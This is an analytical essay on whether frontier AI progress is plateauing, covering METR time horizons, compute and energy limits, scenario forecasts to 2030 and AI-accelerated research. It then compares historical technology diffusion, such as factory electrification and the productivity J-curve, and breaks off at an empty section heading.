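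The leading models crossed most of this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so it may explain part of the faster growth that METR measured around then. It can't explain the growth since August 2025, when GPT-5's time horizon was already over two hours.

Changing the scale could make a steady trend look like an acceleration, or an acceleration look steady. But it could not hide a complete standstill, because equally capable models get equal scores on any scale. So the evidence that progress has continued is firmer than the evidence that it has sped up.

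### METR's reports of November 2026

METR revised its test in early 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* reported that horizons on the new version had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every 3.6 months instead of the seven METR originally estimated. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly. They had started with very little, so they could multiply the amount without much effect on their total spending. Once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

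METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

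The trend also holds despite uncertainty in METR's human completion times, which come from few attempts and are sometimes only estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people remains untested. If it did, the true doubling time could be different.

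Two weeks before the update, METR published a study of a single developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, conducted about fifteen interviews, examined internal data, and used the company's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

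METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, a limit AP (2026) omitted when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

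Even without the redactions, faster progress at Anthropic would not mean that the frontier had sped up as much. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic may have been catching up. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of trend on Anthropic's index, noting that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI. An unusually large increase in training compute could also have brought some future progress forward.

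Epoch AI's public scores point to a similar or smaller effect. The record score rose about 13 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and about 18 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5. Extending the second period to early August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 still held the record, lowers its rate to 15. Progress at the frontier may have sped up slightly, but the result depends too much on the chosen end date to be sure.

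### Do the fitted S-curves hold up?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted S-curves to METR's horizons. Their single S-curve, with a ceiling of about four and a half hours, already looked doubtful after Claude Opus 4.5. The newer estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, far above that ceiling, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is higher. A systematic error in METR's human completion times would not explain the gap, because it would shift the older horizons, and so the ceiling, by a similar factor.

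METR had given a reason to expect this kind of failure. When researchers fit an S-curve to data from only its early part, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

The two-part model has held up longer. Its curve for base models is now hard to test because leading developers build reasoning into their best models. Epoch AI's list of record-holding non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning curve is easier to test because its predictions should fall below METR's exponential trend from about July 2026.

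So far the measurements favour the exponential, since METR still found exponential growth in November. But the two predictions diverged only a few months ago, and small differences between horizons this long are hard to measure. The ECI is also inconclusive so far. No model released between 9 June and early August beat Claude Fable 5's score, which would fit a slowdown, but in early 2025 the record stood for more than three months before progress resumed at its usual pace.

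### Work that is hard to mark

All three measures that sped up in Epoch AI's study rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. If so, these measures could rise quickly while other abilities improve slowly or not at all.

There is good evidence that models are weaker in such work. METR has found that they do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests do. The November update included two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and welcomed the move towards more creative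 evaluations.

But these low scores cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether judgment has plateaued. METR would have to give the same tests to several generations of models to find out. METR has tracked other kinds of work over time and found similar exponential trends at different levels. That is some reason to expect judgment to improve too, though most of those fields had answers that could be marked.

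The largest claimed gap between benchmarks and real work comes from the writer Ramez Naam. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The comparison uses an 80% chance of success instead of the usual 50%. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

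The 26.7-hour figure comes from a formula that converts ECI scores into time horizons, not from a METR measurement. It assumes that an old relationship between the two still holds for much stronger models. If the formula overestimates the horizons, it also exaggerates the gap.

The 80% standard makes the companies' figures look especially low. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's internal horizon at the 50% standard would therefore probably be around two hours, about ten times the 12 minutes at 80%. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in early 2026, so the gap is still large, but much closer to 6 times than to 133.

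Impossible tasks may account for some of it, and Naam acknowledges having received this objection. METR's tasks are well specified, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured horizon could then be a few minutes even if it was excellent at every feasible task.

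Naam's point about growth is more relevant to a plateau. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew much more slowly than the METR-style extrapolation predicted. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often, while researchers wrote code faster and ran more experiments. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those figures, because AI research has many other bottlenecks. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that everyday work improves as fast as benchmark results.

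### One flat year

Frontier AI capabilities are not stalling on tasks that a computer can grade. For work that depends on judgment, nobody has published results over a long enough period to tell. Neither of the two recent claims that progress had hit a wall reflected a plateau in the strict sense. The first, in late 2024, arose from diminishing returns to one method, and the second arose because GPT-5 disappointed many users as a product.

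Epoch AI's scores show one period that looks like a real plateau, but it ended before either of those claims was made. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5 from the year before. No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus did so by 0.3 points at the end of February 2024.

Some of this may be noise. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the true gain over the year could have been several points. The index also covers mainly released models, and developers may have had better unreleased ones.

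Weaker models kept improving in the meantime. LLaMA-65B, the strongest openly downloadable model on the index in February 2023, scored 109.7. By December, Mixtral 8x7B had reached 118.0, closing about half the gap to GPT-4. The frontier hardly moved that year, but more people could run a fairly capable model on their own machines.

The flat period ended quickly. By September 2024, less than seven months after Claude 3 Opus, o1-mini had raised the record by another 10 points.

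## How likely is a plateau by 2030?

Frontier capability stayed flat for a year after GPT-4, but one plateau is a poor guide to how likely another is. Governments have avoided estimating that likelihood. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the British government each published scenarios for AI in 2030 without saying how likely any of them was.

### The OECD's four scenarios

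*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out the OECD's scenarios, based on evidence available up to October 2025. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and asked a larger group of specialists to check the result. They described each scenario using nine scales of ability, from language to robotics, on which 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. Hobbs and colleagues also projected the time horizon for software tasks forward from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes.

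| Scenario | Assumed growth of the time horizon | Horizon in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | The speed of airliners since 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
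| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The days in these projections are 24 hours long, so "2 days" means about 48 hours of human work, more than a normal working week. The growth rates are only illustrative. In the fastest scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If it took 3% less, AI would reach the same level in 2034, and if it took 30% less, in 2027.

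In the stall scenario, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They know a great deal and handle short, clearly defined tasks, but people have to give them detailed instructions and check the results. They lose track of longer tasks and can't learn lasting new skills once they are in use. Progress stops because existing methods no longer produce gains or developers can't scale them further, and nobody finds a replacement. A collapse in investment or a change in government policy could also stop progress.

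If progress merely slows, AI systems in 2030 reason like researchers in the more structured parts of mathematics and science, and do computer work that would take a person hours or days. People still define the tasks and review important decisions, and robots mostly stay in controlled places such as laboratories and warehouses.

Hobbs and colleagues found serious arguments for and against each scenario. Larger training runs seemed to yield less than developers had hoped, and reasoning training might not help much outside mathematics and programming. But five years without a useful new method would be unusual, and even disappointing returns normally bring some improvement. The experts' expectations matched the two middle scenarios, though some also thought a halt plausible. A scenario is plausible here if the evidence can't exclude it, so the four scenarios aren't necessarily equally likely.

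### Britain's scenarios have no stall

The UK's Government Office for Science sets out five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). Progress slows in two, continues in two, takes off in one and stalls in none. Even the report's lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026.

In both slowdown scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts wherever a computer can check the answers. It remains weak at open-ended tasks, original insight and retaining skills it learns while in use. In Slow Burn, the slowdown comes from scarce compute, the limits of current designs and a lack of good data on specialised work. In Open Frontier, an international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. AI companies lose value in 2028 in both scenarios.

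The British scenarios could draw on eight more months of evidence than the OECD's, which may explain why they leave out a stall. They were also designed to test government plans, and a world in which AI stays the same would test few of those plans. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that a stall is unlikely.

### What AI has already passed

In software, the OECD's stall scenario was out of date almost as soon as it was published. It capped AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete measured by how long people take, at four hours in 2030. METR estimated a horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same month. If horizons then kept doubling every 3.6 months, they reached 48 hours in about September 2026, the slowdown scenario's figure for 2030. METR's tests are too unreliable at that length to confirm whether they did.

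The scenario also limited AI to "some university level mathematics". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists achievements well beyond that. AI has proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the advantages of quantum computers, in the proof-checking language Lean. It has also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems lose track of what they are doing on longer tasks.

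Other parts of the stall scenario have held up better. GO-Science still expects that, if progress slows, AI in 2030 will have trouble retaining new skills and will guide robots only through repetitive tasks in controlled settings. But any plateau before 2030 would now have to start from a higher general level than that of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for this, giving the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

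### When the inputs could run short

The compute used to train the largest models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that this growth could continue until 2030, when a single training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Chip production would become a limit around then or slightly later.

Reasoning training should reach a limit sooner. Hobbs and colleagues expected growth in its compute to slow in 2026 from about tenfold a year to fourfold, or 60% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. The effect of this slowdown has not yet appeared in METR's measurements, which were still rising exponentially in November.

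Whitfill and colleagues calculated that slower compute growth would delay a one-month time horizon by four years. The delay would be longer for longer tasks and for higher reliability, because more of the necessary progress would have to come after compute growth had slowed. An employer who needs AI to succeed 80% of the time would therefore wait longer than one who can accept 50%.

Electricity is likely to limit training runs from around 2030. By then the largest run could need about 6 gigawatts, compared with roughly 20 for all US data centres when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but they need permission to build them. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin's article for the news site The Next Web (2026, in *Stanford AI100 report*). The 2030 estimate predates those votes, so the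 limit may arrive sooner.

Data could run short at about the same time as chips. Developers' demand for text is growing faster than the web, though they can also use video, audio and problems written by AI. AI100, the main subject of Constantin's article, is a Stanford study in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its panel of twelve, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, concluded in November 2026 that new, high-quality data was already running short and that compute for frontier models cost too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

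That is a forecast of a change in method rather than a plateau. Developers have relied on longer reasoning since 2024, and progress did not slow when they began. A data shortage would probably affect some skills more than others, because AI-written problems are most useful where a computer can check the answers. AI could keep improving at mathematics and programming while levelling off at other work.

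Money could run short before electricity does. The cost of compute for a frontier training run grew 2.8-fold each year from 2015 to 2024. Rapid revenue growth helps to pay for this. Todd calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the AI100 panel found that AI "is not yet paying its way", and OpenAI projects that its compute spending will grow more slowly from about 2028.

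Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the compute chips deliver per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms have the same effect as tripling compute. Together, these factors increase "effective compute" about 11-fold a year. If investment stopped growing, the other two would still increase it 4.5-fold a year, which is 62% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale.

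That assumes algorithms keep improving regardless of compute. If better algorithms require more compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, progress would fall to 31% of its earlier pace. The same calculation applies to electricity. The power used in training grew 2.3-fold a year while compute grew about fourfold, so more efficient chips and longer runs must have accounted for the remaining factor of 1.7.

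| What stops growing | Pace if algorithms improve regardless | Pace if better algorithms require more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 62% | 31% |
| Electricity for the largest training runs | 66% | 40% |

Neither freeze would stop progress. A fall to 31% would count as a plateau in the strict sense, while a fall to 66% would be a noticeable slowdown.

No one can estimate when research ideas might run out. If algorithms stopped improving while everything else continued, effective compute would grow at 55% of its earlier pace. How suddenly algorithms could stop improving depends on where the improvements come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed most of them to the transformer, but Genewein and colleagues attribute them largely to many small changes. If Genewein and colleagues are right, ideas are more likely to run out gradually than all at once.

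### AI that speeds up AI research

The main argument against a plateau is that AI now helps to build its successors and could make up for some of these shortages. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

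This counts against Whitfill and colleagues' proposed rule that progress speeds up only when compute growth does. If AI labour can substitute for compute, a chip shortage should slow progress less than they calculated. But the evidence comes from one company, which redacted much of it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links:

more capable AI → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable AI

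Davidson now considers the link between capability and labour much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the ECI recently brought a large increase in useful research labour. That link could still fail if AI helps with only part of the job. If researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that AI can't do, even instant, free code would at most double their output. Kwa, of METR, similarly argues that a large increase in coding speed may bring a much smaller increase in research speed, though some colleagues disagree.

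Researchers' impressions don't help much in measuring this. In an early-2025 trial that Hobbs and colleagues cite, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, but the developers believed they were working faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save.

More labour may also fail to produce much more research, because experiments need chips. Davidson points out that progress roughly doubled in speed without any acceleration in compute, which rules out the strictest version of this objection. A chip shortage could still appear later, once many more AI researchers are competing for the same chips. Some new algorithms are also useful only in very large training runs, so developers might have to keep scaling up to benefit from them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but its forecast extends only to late 2027, before OpenAI's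 compute growth is due to slow.

Finally, the same research effort may yield smaller capability gains as the easier discoveries run out. Davidson thinks recent progress makes this a little less worrying, because reinforcement learning gave larger gains for the same effort. But one would also expect large gains in the steep middle of an S-curve, so they are weak evidence about how much the next method will yield.

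Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, one unit of improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce r more units, which lead to another r², and so on. The total is 1/(1 − r) units if r is below 1, and the process sustains itself if r is 1 or more. Naam's estimate would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback would make each improvement only 11% to 25% larger.

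In September, Naam gave the lack of visible acceleration as one reason for doubt. METR's report has since weakened that point, at least for Anthropic. Naam also argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. That objection holds, because AI could do a great deal of research and still only offset the rising difficulty.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme outcome, in which growth heads towards infinity on a fixed date, is possible only if the time needed for each round of the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. That can't happen as long as developers need weeks or months to train and test each model, but progress could still be faster than exponential.

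The feedback can therefore be too weak for an explosion but strong enough to prevent a plateau. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI automates the research, even without a runaway loop. That could make up for a freeze in spending, unless better algorithms require more compute, in which case the automated researchers would be short of chips too.

Genewein and colleagues ask whether progress will level off near human intelligence. A stall at exactly that level would be a coincidence, because limits on electricity and money aren't tied to human ability. By then AI would also be adding a great deal of research labour, so a stall is more likely earlier, while research still depends mostly on people. Data could be an exception, since a model that learns only from human work might level off close to the human level, but reinforcement learning makes this less of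 a constraint.

### What forecasters expect

Few forecasts give a probability for a plateau. *Preparing for the age of AI*, a German project by the appliedAI Institute, puts it at 5% over 36 months. Its experts last reviewed their assessment on 6 August 2026, so the forecast runs to August 2029. If the monthly risk stayed constant, the chance would be about 7% by the end of 2030. The risk will probably rise, however, because electricity, chips and data are all more likely to run short towards the end of the decade.

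Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. AI could improve steadily throughout the 2030s and still not reach full automation until 2040, so the other 80% is not Erdil's probability of a plateau.

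The shortest timelines come from extending METR's findings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the same kind of extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, less than a year away. Both extrapolations are based on a short period of acceleration at one company.

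Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, multiplying effective compute by 1,000. But they think current methods could equally reach their natural limits by then.

A complete halt before 2031 looks unlikely, because several inputs would have to fail together while AI contributed little to research. A plateau in which progress runs at less than half the recent pace for a year or more is more plausible, especially from 2028, when spending may slow. A 5% or even 7% chance seems too low for such a plateau, but there isn't enough evidence to give a precise figure.

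### What would settle the disagreement

The next two years should help test these explanations. If the feedback compounds, Anthropic's rate of improvement should be well above its present level by late 2027, and other developers should speed up similarly. If Naam is right, the rate should settle or fall back as research gets harder. If compute matters most, progress should slow soon after growth in compute does, however much research AI is doing.

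Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that it already has. A company can cross the threshold without the acceleration compounding, so the rates measured afterwards will be more informative.

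Those measurements will have to cover several developers and include work that a computer can't mark. Epoch AI found its clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, which are also the parts of AI research that are easiest to automate. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, which will make a plateau harder to recognise.

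## Why did earlier technologies take decades to pay off?

Better AI models do little for an economy until people use them productively, and with most earlier technologies that took decades. Part of the delay came from the technologies themselves, which often started out weak and expensive. Much of the rest came from reorganising around them.

### How long countries took to adopt new technologies

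*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and personal computers. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. An earlier version of the study gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, but personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

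Records rarely show when a technology first arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew. Growth is fastest just after adoption and then slows, so if growth is still slowing sharply, the country probably adopted the technology recently. They estimate that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina followed in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. They discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

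The dates also mark only the start of a technology's use. Wide, productive use comes later, so the full adoption lag is longer than 45 years.

Countries have adopted newer technologies with shorter lags. The lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

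| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of this shortening is an artefact of the data. The 4G data end in 2023, so a country that adopts it 30 years late can't yet appear in them. They also count people within range of a network, whether or not they use it. But this can't explain the trend before 1950, because those technologies have had plenty of time to spread.

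Simply extending the trend to AI does not work, because if lags had kept falling by 4.3 years per decade after the personal computer, they would have reached zero in about 2006.

Even recent inventions, such as solar power and electric cars, can spread slowly if they are expensive or need improvement. The steam engine had the same problem. Roots of Progress (2024) recounts that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It burned so much fuel that it was worth using mainly at coal mines, and its back-and-forth motion was unsuitable for turning a millstone. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to power ships and trains.

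Roots of Progress expects AI to take decades too, partly because the models of 2024 could barely plan. That limitation is shrinking much faster than the steam engine's limitations did. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people, has grown from less than an hour in 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026.

### How electricity changed the factory

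In the 1980s, many economists wondered why computers had raised measured productivity so little. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David found a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory of the early 1880s. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another order would have suited the work better. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

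The first factories to use electric motors, from about 1883, mostly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, while the work itself stayed the same. The switch could save money if a factory needed little power or was far from a cheap source of it.

In the 1890s some manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric ran 43 motors in about 40 workshops at its Schenectady plant, and could switch off any idle shop. Group drive, as engineers called it, typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy was about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so these savings reduced total costs by less than 1%.

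The big gains came from putting a separate motor on every machine. This was expensive, because each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, and a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. But once the shafts were gone, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories, because the building no longer had to support the shafting.

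By 1901 manufacturers using electric drive were reporting 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Many of these reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so typical gains may have been smaller. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

Electric motors supplied more than half of the power for factory machinery before they made much visible difference to productivity. Their share was less than 5% in 1899 and 25% in 1909. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, it was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, US manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap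 was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked. It did not pay to scrap a serviceable building designed for steam, so the best layouts spread mainly through new plants, many of them built during the investment boom of the 1920s. Electricity also became much cheaper from about 1914, as regional utilities built larger power stations.

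Rising wages, as well as electricity, contributed to the boom in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe ended during the First World War, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers had a strong reason to use labour better, and they became choosier about whom they hired. David and Wright think electrification and the changes in the labour market reinforced each other. A country that adopted a similar technology without the pressure of high wages might have waited longer for the benefits.

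### The other investments a technology needs

Economists call the new layouts, skills and supply networks complementary investments, because they make the technology much more valuable. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies, which have uses across many industries, depend heavily on these investments. For AI, they list new processes, products, business models and skills.

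No single firm can make all these investments. A factory could redesign its own floor, but it needed a utility to supply cheap power and architects who knew how to design for electric motors. Cars needed roads, filling stations and repair shops. A technology also spreads more easily once suppliers agree on standards, because buyers can then combine equipment from different suppliers. Each party may wait for the others to move first, so a clearly better technology can still spread slowly.

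Sometimes a supplier has reason to break the deadlock. Edison's electric company encouraged factories to buy motors because its generators, already in place for evening lighting, stood largely idle during the day. Henry Ford let other manufacturers study his assembly line, and David and Wright say this openness helped the method spread quickly in the 1920s.

### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment costs money before it brings any in. Suppose a firm produces 100 a year. For three years it diverts staff and equipment worth 5 a year into redesigning its work, so its measured output falls to 95. From the fourth year, the redesign adds 8 a year.

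| Year | Measured output | Cumulative gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | −5 |
| 2 | 95 | −10 |
| 3 | 95 | −15 |
| 4 | 108 | −7 |
| 5 | 108 | +1 |

The firm recovers its losses towards the end of the fifth year. On a graph, its measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' model, the dip in productivity comes partly from how output is measured. In each of the first three years, the firm produces goods worth 95 and a better organisation worth 5, but national accounts usually record only the goods. Productivity therefore seems to have fallen by 5% when it has not changed. In the fourth year, measured output jumps by almost 14%, from 95 to 108. In the accounts, the whole rise appears to come from that year's labour and capital, although part of it is a return on the 15 that the firm invested earlier.

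When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected US figures for such investments in computer hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. The gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004, according to the 2018 version of their paper. Official statistics therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The effect of AI was still small in 2018, but growing.

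The example also shows why the time between jumps in AI matters. If a new generation of models makes the redesign obsolete at the end of year four, the firm never recovers the 7 it has lost. A manager who expects this might sensibly put off the redesign. But if the new models fit into the redesigned work, the firm gains from them almost at once, and the earlier investment becomes more valuable.

### Evidence from factories that use AI

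In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a J-curve in tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. This was mostly before chatbots, when industrial AI meant systems such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts demand.

Factories that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after controlling for many other differences between plants. Struggling plants might have adopted AI to try to recover, which would produce the same pattern. This explanation is somewhat less likely because McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that AI was more common in larger plants and in those with structured management and newer digital systems.

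A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of about 44%. This estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had the necessary skills, and McElheran and colleagues do not think it is typical of well-prepared firms. Plants with and without those skills probably differ in other ways too, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

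The losses in this study were real, unlike the accounting illusion in the example. Factories that adopted AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well for them, such as careful tracking of production.

Early adopters that survived grew faster later on. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker by 2021. But a study of survivors leaves out firms that AI may have helped put out of business. The results support the shape of the J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues couldn't tell how long the dip lasts because they didn't know the year in which each plant had adopted AI.

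### Why costly errors slow things down

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They treat highly consequential tasks separately because people adopt new technology more cautiously when mistakes do serious harm. In a conversation with Cotra (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*), Narayanan added that AI systems have to learn to handle unusual cases, and that much of this learning must happen in real organisations doing real work. Customers may not want a system to make its mistakes on them.

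Narayanan thinks that where AI agents succeed depends largely on how much harm their errors do. An agent that writes a research report is already useful because the reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but an agent that shops for its user can spend money on the wrong thing.

A calculation shows how much this can slow adoption. Suppose an AI system saves a firm £20 on each case it handles. If an error costs £200, the system is worth using as long as it gets fewer than one case in ten wrong. If an error costs £200,000, the limit is one in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the system meets the first standard, the firm needs to see about 30 cases in a row without an error. For the second, it needs about 30,000. At 100 cases a day, the first test takes a morning and the second takes 300 working days, during which a person has to check every result.

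Cotra replied that AI might not need real organisations for much of its learning. Developers could train it on games, programming and simulated workplaces, or on work inside their own companies, and the skills might carry over. Narayanan agreed that if they did, this would be evidence against a speed limit. But a hospital, for example, would still want evidence of how the system performed on its own patients, and might want it again for each new model.

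Cotra also worried that the effects might come late and all at once. AI companies could use their best systems mainly for research, while the rest of the world saw little change, and then release something far more capable than anyone was ready for. Narayanan expects the effects outside the companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them, but he said he would change his mind substantially if AI companies began letting AI lead teams, decide what to buy and handle large sums of money. METR found that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, which partly fits what Narayanan described, but the finding is little evidence of how much authority the company gives its systems.

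### Does AI need new wiring?

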